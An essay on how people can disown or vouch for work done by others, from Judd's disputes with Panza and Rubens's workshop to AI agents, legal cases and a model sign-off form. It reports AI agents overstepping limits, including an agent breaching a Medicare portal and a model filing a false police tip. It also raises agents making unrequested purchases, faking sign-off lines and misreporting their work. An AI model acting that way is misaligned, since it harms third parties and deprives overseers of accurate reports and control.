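Panza had the seven boxes made in Milan in 1976. Judd saw photographs and objected to the prominent screws and edges. In notes reproduced in the Judd Foundation's *Una stanza per Panza*, the studio complained that a steel work shown in Düsseldorf in 1980 had uneven colour and a bottom flange fitted in a way Judd never used. When four plywood works went on show in Madrid in 1988, Judd's carpenter, Peter Ballantine, listed their faults. The plywood had a poplar core instead of American Douglas fir, the fasteners were the wrong kind, and some pieces had plywood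 backs, which Judd's never had.

These may sound like small complaints, but a plain plywood box consists of little except its material, its proportions and its joints.

Panza had some reasonable answers. He held written permissions, and he said in 1990 that a collector's freedom of interpretation was "very limited" and that he had to make sure the object conformed to the project. He also pointed out that artists die, so their instructions should be clear enough for somebody to follow a century later. In December 1989 he offered to pay for Judd to come and see each new installation, and proposed that an independent expert decide whether it was correct if the two of them disagreed.

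On the plan view, this is the right procedure, because an expert can compare a box with a specification. Judd found the idea outrageous. He held the acceptance view: his assistant had written to Panza in 1980 that nobody can know a piece is right "until it is made, installed, and seen", and that Judd or his representatives had to do the seeing. But the certificates Judd had sold were closer to the plan view. Even so, he might well have won before Panza's expert, because permission to build a work in exact compliance with instructions doesn't cover building it badly. Ballantine had specified Douglas fir in a document of August 1975, and poplar was used instead.

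The authority view adds less here than usual. Panza was a buyer who had the sculptures made for his own purposes, so Judd did not have to answer for them as a principal answers for an agent working on her behalf.

The dispute became public over a wall in Panza's villa at Varese, in northern Italy. The wall was made of galvanised iron plates, was five feet high, and stood eight inches in front of the real walls of a room. Buskirk (2003), in *The Contingent Object of Contemporary Art*, recounts that the Ace Gallery in Los Angeles asked to borrow it in 1989. Panza authorised the gallery to make another one there, which saved shipping the original. Three weeks after the opening, the gallery's owner telephoned Judd about the new wall while Judd was in the city for a different exhibition. Judd went to the gallery on a Saturday and insisted that it destroy the wall. The gallery had done so by Monday,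 and he took the panels to Texas to make sure. In March 1990 he placed an advertisement in *Art in America* saying that the gallery had shown an installation "wrongly attributed to Donald Judd".

Panza had some basis for having a copy made if the terms about temporary copies applied to this wall, but he had no basis for leaving Judd to hear of it by chance.

### "Peter Ballantine has the construction information"

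Somebody added those words by hand to the certificate for the seven boxes. Karol points out that the certificate counts this information as part of the document, so anyone who wanted to comply exactly had to follow what Ballantine knew. Some of that knowledge was on paper, such as the specification of fir, and the rest was his skill from years of building plywood works for Judd. Judd thought that Ballantine "alone can make plywood pieces". So although the certificate seemed to let the owner use any competent carpenter, in practice he could use only Ballantine. Panza had the plywood works made in Europe because, he said, making them in America would have cost twice as much.

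Panza's remark about the next century applies to this arrangement. A plan that depends on what one craftsman knows can't be carried out after his death unless he has trained someone else. LeWitt's instructions also relied on trained drafters, but several people could do that work.

Specifications for AI agents often contain similar notes. Suppose the programmer writes "use the finance team's date format, Maria knows it" to an agent that can't contact Maria. The agent picks a sensible format, but finance can't read the file. The programmer can hardly disown the result, because she referred the agent to information it could not get. If the agent could have messaged Maria but didn't, the programmer's position is more like Judd's, because she had said where to find the missing part of the plan.

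### Three versions of one work

Judd's long plywood piece *Lisson* was first shown at the Lisson Gallery in London in 1974. The gallery dismantled it after the show, and the parts were thrown away. Kenney (2019) reports in *Conceptual and Minimalist trove raises bedeviling questions for the Guggenheim* that Panza bought the work in 1975 as a set of specifications, along with fifteen others.

In 1983 Panza lent the specifications to the Museum of Contemporary Art in Los Angeles. The museum planned to use its own carpenters, but Judd made it hire Ballantine. After the show, Panza did not want to keep what Ballantine had built, because he thought he could always have it made again for another room. Judd was furious. The parts disappeared and everyone assumed they were lost.

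Panza had a third version made in 1988 for a show in Geneva, without telling Judd. The hall was sixty feet long, much longer than the earlier rooms, so this version was longer too. It used poorer plywood and, unlike the others, did not reach from wall to wall. The Solomon R. Guggenheim Museum in New York received this version when it bought some 350 works from Panza between 1990 and 1992. Judd had protested against the purchase, and he died in 1994.

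After years of research, the museum created a new status for such objects in 2016. The Guggenheim's *Collections Management Policy* (2024) allows it to "decommission" a work that is historically important but not viable because of its condition or doubts about its authenticity. The museum keeps and cares for the work but marks it as not for exhibition. It can reverse the decision if new information conclusively supports the work. The museum decommissioned *Lisson* in 2016, then reinstated it after the parts from 1983 were found in storage in Los Angeles and Ballantine helped to rebuild the piece. In April 2019 the museum showed sections of the good and bad versions together. By then it had decommissioned sixteen works by Judd, according to Kenney, though the Judd Foundation counts fifteen objects.

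Judd's position was a little narrower than the museum's. In 1990 he accepted the version Ballantine had made in Los Angeles "for the space in MOCA", the museum there. He did not say whether he would accept it in a tower gallery in New York.

Karol criticised the museum in Hyperallergic's *Why Did the Guggenheim Decommission a Donald Judd?* He thought it entirely reasonable to stop showing Panza's objects. But the museum had decommissioned the works themselves, including plans not yet built, which it decided should stay unbuilt. If the parts of *Lisson* had not turned up, the public would have lost a work from 1974 because of a bad copy from 1988. Karol also doubted that the museum could easily reverse its decision later, because Ballantine and others like him would not be around for ever.

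A defender of the museum could reply that Judd had asked that nobody make any more of his works after his death. Karol answers that American law gives an artist few rights of this kind, and that Judd's wishes in 1990 should not automatically override what he had sold in the 1970s. According to Karol, the museum accepts that it has the legal right to build the works.

The museum's team replied in August 2020. *Guggenheim's Panza Collection Team Responds* (Rodney, 2020) quotes the team as finding "many important points" in the article but also "several errors and misstatements". Karol had described decommissioned works as removed from the permanent collection and never exhibited. The museum's current rules keep them in the collection and allow it to show them for teaching, though only rarely. But the rules confirm his main complaint, since a decommissioned work that nobody has built "shall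 remain unrealized".

I think Karol is right that there are two decisions here. Judd had good grounds for disowning the plywood boxes Panza made, because they broke the conditions of the permission. Those grounds don't extend to a plan that nobody has yet carried out badly. A programmer who throws away her agent's code has not withdrawn the specification, and she can still give it to another agent.

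Not all artists want to disown imperfect versions of their work. The Guggenheim has four versions of a neon sign by Bruce Nauman, two of them in visibly duller red glass than the original. Nauman's approved fabricator later found a stock of the original tubing and made the museum a more faithful copy, but Nauman was happy with all four versions.

An artist can disown even something he made with his own hands. In 1988 Damien Hirst painted coloured spots on a wall in a London house and wrote a certificate requiring the owner to paint them out before anyone remade the work elsewhere. The owner moved, Hirst reportedly made a new version on canvas, and nobody painted over the wall. When later owners of the house tried to sell the original spots, Hirst's lawyers told them not to call the work a Hirst. Withdrawing a name can make an object unsellable, but it doesn't change who made it, and nobody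 disputed that Hirst had painted the spots.

### Approving something after the fact

Judd did once approve something Panza had made without him. The iron wall at Varese was already up when Judd first saw it in 1976. The stone floor was slightly hollow, so the panels rested on a strip of wood, which spoiled the effect of one flat plane in front of another. The surface was different from the first version's, and the corner panels were the wrong width. Galvanising the panels again would have cost too much, and it was too late to cut them to fit. "Finally I gave in," he wrote, and approved the wall "after the fact".

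In agency law this is called ratification, and it makes an unauthorised act count as if the principal had authorised it from the start. Strictly, Judd's approval does not qualify, because a principal can ratify only an act done, or apparently done, on her behalf, and Panza was building for himself. The rules of ratification are still a good guide to when late approval should count. The rules below follow the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law.

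A principal can ratify what her agent did by saying so, or by behaving in a way that justifies others in assuming that she consents. Suppose a steward who was sent to sell apples also sells the orchard. If the owner learns of the sale and keeps the money, she has ratified it. She can also ratify it by staying silent, if she knows what he did and anyone who objected would have spoken up by then. Judd did not ratify the plywood boxes by silence, since he and his studio sent Panza objections for years, including a letter with six pages of corrections. He did keep the money Panza had paid for the certificates, but that money was for a permission, and by keeping it Judd did not approve work that the permission didn't cover.

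The principal must also know the material facts. If the steward has hidden from her that the buyer may cut down the trees, her approval does not bind her. An exception applies if she realises that she doesn't know the facts and approves anyway, because she may have chosen to take the risk. A programmer who accepts two thousand lines of code in bulk without reading them knows that she hasn't read them. By the standard of ratification, she can't easily complain afterwards that she didn't know what they contained, unless the agent's report misled her about them.

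Finally, the principal has to ratify the whole transaction or none of it. The orchard's owner can't keep the price and refuse to honour the steward's promise to mend the buyer's fence, because that would hold the buyer to a bargain he didn't agree to.

This last rule matters less for an AI agent's code than for its dealings with outsiders. If an agent changes ten files on a programmer's own machine, she can keep nine and reject the tenth, because no outsider is involved. But suppose she asks it to find a way to convert some files, and it signs her company up for a year's subscription to a conversion service. If she discovers this and keeps using the service for a month, she can't then refuse to pay on the grounds that she only wanted a free tool. She also can't keep the low price and reject the twelve-month term that came with it.

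Lawyers might object that there is nothing to ratify in this example. A program is legally an instrument, not an agent, so the purchase may have been the company's own act from the beginning. That would make it even harder for her to disown. She would do best to cancel the purchase as soon as she finds out.

### When a company's software has spoken for it

Air Canada tried to disown its chatbot's promise of a bereavement refund by treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) called this "a remarkable submission". The airline's better argument was that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which barred claims for the discount after travel. The tribunal replied that the passenger, Jake Moffatt, had no reason to think one part of the airline's website more reliable than another. It held the airline responsible for everything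 on the site, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and he had relied on the answer. It did not hold that the airline's policy had changed. Air Canada could still say that the chatbot had got the policy wrong and refuse late claims from people who had read the correct page. So the airline could disown the promise as a statement of its policy but still had to compensate Moffatt. This small-claims decision does not bind other courts, though California has since ruled out a similar excuse by statute, in AB 316.

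It is even harder for a principal to disown work she has signed. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a lawyer wrote a brief, had ChatGPT improve it and filed it without reading it through. Of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in his opening brief, 21 were invented. He told the court he had not known that such systems make up legal sources. Nobody thought he had invented the quotations or wanted them, but the California Court of Appeal fined him $10,000 because a lawyer has to read and verify every citation he files.

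Companies do sometimes escape liability for what their systems produce. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The product carried warnings that it could be wrong, and the journalist soon realized the story was false and never published it. Moffatt, by contrast, believed what he read and bought a ticket. The two cases came out differently in good part because the readers acted differently, and very little because of what either company intended to say.

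### Two incidents in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government was not told until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November 2026, reports that the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune.

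In July one of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed a group of such incidents on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It judged their impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

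Neither company had asked for these acts, and it would be strange to call Anthropic the tip's author the way Judd was the author of his boxes. On the plan view and the acceptance view, neither company endorses what happened. This lack of endorsement did little to help the police, who needed to know that the tip was false, or the Australian government, which needed to know that someone had got into its portal. On the authority view, the companies owed them an explanation because the agents were doing the companies' work.

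In both cases, officials complained about the delay as well as the act. A false statement can keep misleading people until someone withdraws it, so a principal who wants to disown one has to tell whoever received it. Judd had to do something similar when he paid for an advertisement, because visitors had already been seeing a wall with his name on it for three weeks. A principal can't withdraw what she hasn't noticed, and her silence until then doesn't imply approval. But people can still ask why she took so long to find out.

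The clinic manager whose booking page stores patients' symptoms for ever is in a similar position on a smaller scale. She can truthfully tell her patients that it wasn't her idea, but she will find it harder to argue that she never authorised it, because deciding how long to keep the data was part of the job she gave the agent. Whatever she says, she has to have the old entries deleted, and she has to tell the patients if anyone read them without permission.

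## What a sign-off should state and how to check it

Suppose the clinic manager approved the booking page by clicking a button just before it went live. The log shows her name and the time, but her patients could read that approval in three ways. On the plan view, she confirmed that the page follows the note she gave the agent. On the acceptance view, she confirmed that she had examined certain parts and was satisfied with them, so she ought to list them. On the authority view, she promised to answer for the page, regardless of which parts she had examined.

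Each claim needs its own evidence. A colleague can test the first by comparing the page with the note. To test the second, he would have to find out what she looked at and whether she understood it. The third is a promise, so nobody can be sure she will keep it until a patient complains.

A great deal of work now goes out on approvals that don't show what the signer was claiming. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's report that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it. "Approve" could mean anything from reading every line to glancing at the test results.

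### Rubens's list for Dudley Carleton

In 1618 Sir Dudley Carleton, the English ambassador in The Hague, offered Rubens a collection of classical statues in exchange for paintings. According to Freedberg, he wanted every picture to be by Rubens's own hand or at least finished by it. On 28 April Rubens sent him a list of what was available, with sizes, prices and details of who had painted what. Schmiedlechner (2021), in *Rubens's Studio*, counts twelve paintings on the list, of which Rubens had painted only five entirely by himself. Freedberg quotes these entries, among others:

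| Picture | Who painted it, according to Rubens | Price in florins |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Rubens, except for the eagle, by Frans Snyders | 500 |
| Daniel among the lions | Rubens alone | 600 |
| Leopards with satyrs and nymphs | Rubens, except for the landscape, by an unnamed specialist | 600 |
| Crucifixion | No hand named, but "perhaps the best thing I have ever done" | 500 |
| Last Judgment | Begun by a pupil, to be retouched throughout by Rubens | 1,200 |

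Rubens also offered a picture of Achilles disguised as a woman, which "the best of my pupils" had painted and Rubens had retouched all over. Scholars usually take this pupil to be Anthony van Dyck, who was already a master himself.

A buyer with such a list can decide how much of Rubens he wants to pay for. Büttner (2017), in *The Hands of Rubens*, quotes a letter in which Rubens told another client that a picture would be "well worth twice as much" if he had done all of it himself. But the price didn't depend only on Rubens's share. The Last Judgment cost twice as much as the Daniel, presumably because its crowded scene took far more work. Rubens also didn't always lose money by admitting he'd had help, since a well-known specialist could make a picture more valuable.

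The entries make different kinds of claim. Rubens had already painted the Daniel, but the Last Judgment was unfinished, and he was promising to retouch it so thoroughly that it "would pass as original". Schmiedlechner argues in *Individual Style and Workshop Production* that in the seventeenth century "original" may have meant only the first version of a composition, whoever painted it. Rubens seems to have known that the word wasn't enough, because he described the Daniel as both original and "entirely by my hand".

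Historians don't fully trust the list. Freedberg finds Rubens's assurances a little too insistent and notes that many of the pictures Carleton received were little more than studio productions. Schmiedlechner warns that Rubens's letters may not always be truthful and reports that Rubens persuaded Carleton to take three works that assistants had mostly painted. Carleton did get the Daniel, and according to the National Gallery of Art's page on the picture, *Daniel in the Lions' Den*, he later gave it to Charles I.

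Carleton could hardly have checked the list by looking at the pictures, because Rubens retouched his pupils' work so that nobody would notice their part in it. Specialists still struggle to tell the difference. Büttner describes two versions of a *Drunken Hercules* in Dresden, one on canvas and one on panel. The museum long took the canvas for Rubens's original. In 1924 the former royal family of Saxony received the panel, then thought to be a copy, in a property settlement. Two years later an art historian showed that the panel was the original, and the museum had to give the family five other paintings to get it back.

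Evidence of how a painter worked can help. An X-ray of another picture that Büttner discusses shows that the painter moved a page boy's head, which a copyist would have had no reason to do. An agent's log can similarly show what the finished code doesn't. But an X-ray that shows a painter changed his mind may not show which painter it was.

Rubens's contracts suggest that a modest claim is easier to keep. In 1620 he promised only to invent the compositions for the Jesuit church in Antwerp, and Van Dyck and other pupils were to carry them out. In 1622 he promised to paint all the human figures himself in the series for Marie de' Medici. Schmiedlechner finds this implausible, given the number of paintings, and thinks the clause was meant to assure the quality.

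### What current signatures secure

The Missouri law behind the Hyatt ruling lets an engineer limit what her seal covers. Under the Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (2005), she attaches a signed and sealed statement that lists the documents, or parts of documents, she is authenticating and disclaims the others. If Jack Gillum had expressly disclaimed the walkway connections at the Hyatt Regency, the fabricator would have had a clear warning that somebody else needed to design them.

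The statute divides a project by document, so it doesn't distinguish between a calculation that the engineer repeated and one that she trusted. Her seal makes her responsible for both. A thief can fake her approval by stealing the seal, as happened in Kentucky, and an engineer can abuse her own seal by stamping drawings she has never read.

The Linux kernel project uses more specific labels. Every change needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that she has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The project's guide to AI coding assistants forbids AI agents to add this line, because only a human can legally certify this. Whoever submits AI-written code must review all of it, add her own "Signed-off-by" line and take full responsibility for the code. She should also name the AI system on an "Assisted-by" line. Other people can add "Tested-by" or "Reviewed-by"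 lines. A reviewer confirms that she has examined the change and knows of no problem that should keep it out, but she expressly doesn't guarantee that it will work.

These lines separate the right to submit code from the work of testing and reviewing it. They are also very easy to fake, because each is just a line of text. The program that records changes to the kernel can add "Signed-off-by" automatically, and an agent with access to the contributor's machine could tell it to. The "Signed-off-by" line gives other developers someone to contact when something breaks, but it is weak evidence that anyone read the code.

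Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) distinguishes between approving a purchase and approving an instruction to make one. As Google announced it in September 2025, a shopper who is present signs a "cart mandate" after her agent has found, say, a pair of running shoes, which fixes the exact items and price. If she wants the agent to buy concert tickets while she is asleep, she signs an "intent mandate" in advance, with limits on price and timing, and the agent can complete a purchase within those limits. Both signatures are cryptographic, so changing the items or the limits afterwards invalidates the signature.

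A cart mandate suits the acceptance view, because the shopper can see what she is about to buy. An intent mandate suits the plan view. If its limits allow a seat behind a pillar, she has authorised the agent to buy one. The cryptography proves that somebody with her key approved those exact terms. It can't show whether that was her or a thief with her unlocked phone, or whether she read the terms before approving them.

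STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to ensure that authors understand their own work. The programme committee complains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each paper needs a video in which one of them explains it.

An author could fake this by reading out a script that an AI system wrote, or by generating the whole video. The experiments with swapped photographs also showed that people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made. But a bad explanation is easier to spot for a proof than for a choice between faces, and an expert may well notice if it skips the difficult step. The committee could make cheating harder by questioning authors live, but that would take an enormous amount of time with the 1,665 submissions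 on the public list in November 2026.

Mathematicians disagree about who should sign AI-made work. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026), about half of new mathematics papers disclose contributions from AI. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

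Part of the trouble is that a list of authors has to both give credit for a proof and identify who answers for it. "Claude" may accurately name who found the proof, but if the paper repeats somebody else's work without acknowledgement, readers will need a person or a company to complain to. Listing OpenAI gives them a company, but doesn't identify who can explain a particular lemma. Mathematicians could print the names of those who found the proof separately from the names of those who answer for it, much as film credits separate roles.

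If a computer has checked every step of a proof, nobody needs to vouch for the steps, but someone still has to confirm that the statement in the computer's language is the theorem people wanted. Li and colleagues argue that the same risk remains with mechanical checks in general, because the specification may not match the goal.

### When a signature is more than a formality

Li and colleagues use the word "anchor" for any point at which human judgement or outside information enters an AI system's work. A sign-off can be an anchor, but they don't think designating a signer is enough. The signer needs adequate evidence, enough time, and the power to override the work or stop it. Someone also has to understand the system and its consequences, and that person's responsibility has to match the control she has. This is close to the test of responsible control for architects. A programmer with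 forty changes to approve in a morning probably wouldn't have enough time.

The evidence often has to come from outside the work. Li and colleagues give a simple proof. Suppose two runs of an agent leave exactly the same record, but only one kept to the goal. A checker who reads only the record has to give both runs the same verdict, so he must be wrong about one of them. Adding a second checker doesn't help if he also reads only that record.

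One of their examples is a report by the consulting firm Deloitte for the Australian government that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The mistake came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media. A manager could have reread the report before signing it and still missed the error, because an invented quotation looks like a real one until somebody opens the judgment. The clinic manager has a similar problem with her patients' data. Code that never deletes an entry looks the same whether the clinic's rule is six months or ten years, so she has to know the rule before she reads the code. Baum and colleagues would have had her write the rule into the agent's agenda at the start.

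The sign-off also has to come in time. Li and colleagues offer a way to work out how long an agent can run between checks. If each step is at least 95% likely to be correct, given that all the earlier ones were, the chance that L steps in a row are all correct is at least 0.95^L. A principal who wants at least an even chance that a stretch of work contains no error should check it after 13 steps at most, because 0.95^13 is about 51% and 0.95^14 is about 49%.

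Frequent checks are not always better than one check at the end. Li and colleagues assume that the checker corrects 99% of faulty stretches of work. Over 100 steps with eight checks, the chance that at least one check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%. With a single check at the end, it is at most 1%, because only one check can fail. But a check at the end comes too late if the agent e-mailed every patient at step 40, so they also recommend checking before any serious, irreversible action.

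People who review AI work are unlikely to correct 99% of its errors. Anthropic's testers let most of the planted dangerous commands through. Li and colleagues warn that reviewers sometimes turn correct output into wrong output, and cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They conclude that an organisation should measure how well its own checks work and report the result. It could measure this by planting a few known faults among the changes its staff review.

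Article 14 of the EU's AI Act includes some of these conditions. It requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, override its output and stop it. The amount of oversight depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Legislators have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

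Article 14 mostly concerns what an overseer can do, so a company could comply with it and still have staff who approve everything. It also would not cover most of the work in this report's examples, because an ordinary booking page or export function is probably not high-risk.

### Which decisions to check

The booking page involved 100 open decisions, and the clinic manager would have rejected 8 of the agent's choices. Suppose 4 of the 8 are so bad that the page should not go live. She has time to check about a quarter of the open decisions, and if she looks at a bad one, she has an 80% chance of noticing the problem.

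If she picks 25 decisions at random, each bad one has a 25% chance of being in her sample and an 80% chance of being spotted if it is. That makes a 20% chance of catching it and an 80% chance of missing it. The chance of missing all four is therefore about 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. In general:

chance of missing every fault ≈ (1 − nd/N)^K

Here N is the number of decisions, n is the number she checks, d is her chance of spotting a fault she looks at, and K is the number of faults. The formula is slightly too pessimistic because she never draws the same decision twice. The exact figure is 40.5%.

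A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the page is safe. Even if 12 of the 100 decisions were unacceptable, she would miss all of them about 6% of the time.

Now suppose she checks the 20 decisions that could do the most harm, and that these include three of the four faults. The chance that she misses all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. She does much better than with the random sample and checks five fewer decisions. But she can't find the fourth fault, because it isn't among the 20.

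The advantage depends on how well she ranks the decisions. If her top 20 contained only one of the faults, she would miss it 20% of the time. If her ranking were no better than chance, she would miss all four about 49% of the time. The agent's report is a poor basis for a ranking because such reports can leave out most of what the agent did. She could instead start from the possible harms by asking what the page stores, who can read it, what it sends out and what nobody could undo. Someone who knows about medical privacy would probably rank the decisions better.

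The result also depends on how well she spots faults. At the 13.6% success rate of Anthropic's testers, she would miss all three faults in her top 20 about 64% of the time. With the random sample, she would miss all four about 87% of the time. The calculation also assumes that missing one fault doesn't make her more likely to miss another. If all three concern privacy and she knows nothing about privacy, she may well miss them all.

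She could use the five checks she saved on a random sample of the other 80 decisions. This gives her only a 5% chance of catching the fourth fault, and she would have to check 50 of the 80 for an even chance. The five checks are still worth making, because if they turn up a serious fault, she learns that her ranking was bad and that she should check more decisions.

### A model sign-off

The manager's sign-off for the booking page could look like this:

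| Line | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Instructed | I asked for an online booking page in the attached note, which has ten requirements. |
| Examined | I tried out all ten requirements on the finished page. I also went through the 20 open decisions on the attached list, which I thought could do patients the most harm. I rejected two and checked the corrections. |
| Sampled | I picked five of the other 80 open decisions at random and found nothing wrong. |
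| Unexamined | I have not checked the remaining 75 open decisions or the 90 matters of ordinary practice. I have not read the code. |
| Answered for | I will answer to patients for the whole page, including the parts I did not examine. |

Below this she writes her name, the date, a telephone number and the exact version of the page, since an agent could change the page after she signs.

In this example she caught two of the three faults in her top 20, about what one would expect at 80%. The third is still on the page, in a part she truthfully listed as examined, and the fourth is in a part she never examined. If a patient complains about either one, she has to explain how she missed the third fault or why she ranked the part containing the fourth so low. The attached list will show whether her ranking was reasonable.

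The last line covers everything. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposal for managing teams of people and AI systems, similarly has a first principle that every AI output has a named human owner. Nobody has yet tested the proposal in a real organisation. The clinic's owner and the agent's supplier may also be accountable, and the manager can name anyone who helped her check.

If each of the 35 checks takes two minutes, she spends 70 minutes on them, and she or somebody else first has to draw up the list of decisions. Bara points out that an AI system can produce in seconds a twenty-page report that takes hours to validate, and that teams plan for the time to produce it rather than the time to validate it. Seventy minutes seems reasonable for a page that collects medical details, but a programmer who did the same for forty changes a day would need about 47 hours to check one day's changes.

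She should therefore use the full form only when the work reaches outsiders or does something she can't easily undo. For a change to her own files that she can reverse in a minute, she could write "I ran it once and have not read it". Drafts need no sign-off, as Missouri doesn't require an engineer to seal preliminary documents. She should write the lines about what she checked without the agent's help. An agent could fill in the whole form in a second, including a believable number of decisions examined, and the form would then be worth no more than the original click. Her employer could discourage this by occasionally picking an item from her list and asking her about it.

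A more serious objection is that the form makes it easy to disclaim responsibility. A busy manager could list nearly everything as "unexamined" and feel that admitting it was enough. The last line removes some of that temptation, because she must also answer for the parts she didn't examine. But if she gains nothing by admitting that she skipped something, she may be tempted to claim that she examined it.

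I think the second danger is worse, because a false "examined" misleads everyone who relies on the form, while an honest "unexamined" at least warns them. So an employer should treat a long list of unexamined parts as a reason to give the reviewer more time or find a second one, and should not punish her merely for the list. Carleton likewise used Rubens's list as a basis for bargaining. If the clinic's owner reads that nobody has checked 165 decisions and still puts the page online, he should have to explain that choice.

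The clinic also needs a rule about what may never go under "unexamined". For a booking page, that would include who can read the patients' symptoms and when the system deletes that information. If the manager doesn't have time to examine these, or doesn't understand them and can't find anyone who does, she should leave the form unsigned and the page offline.
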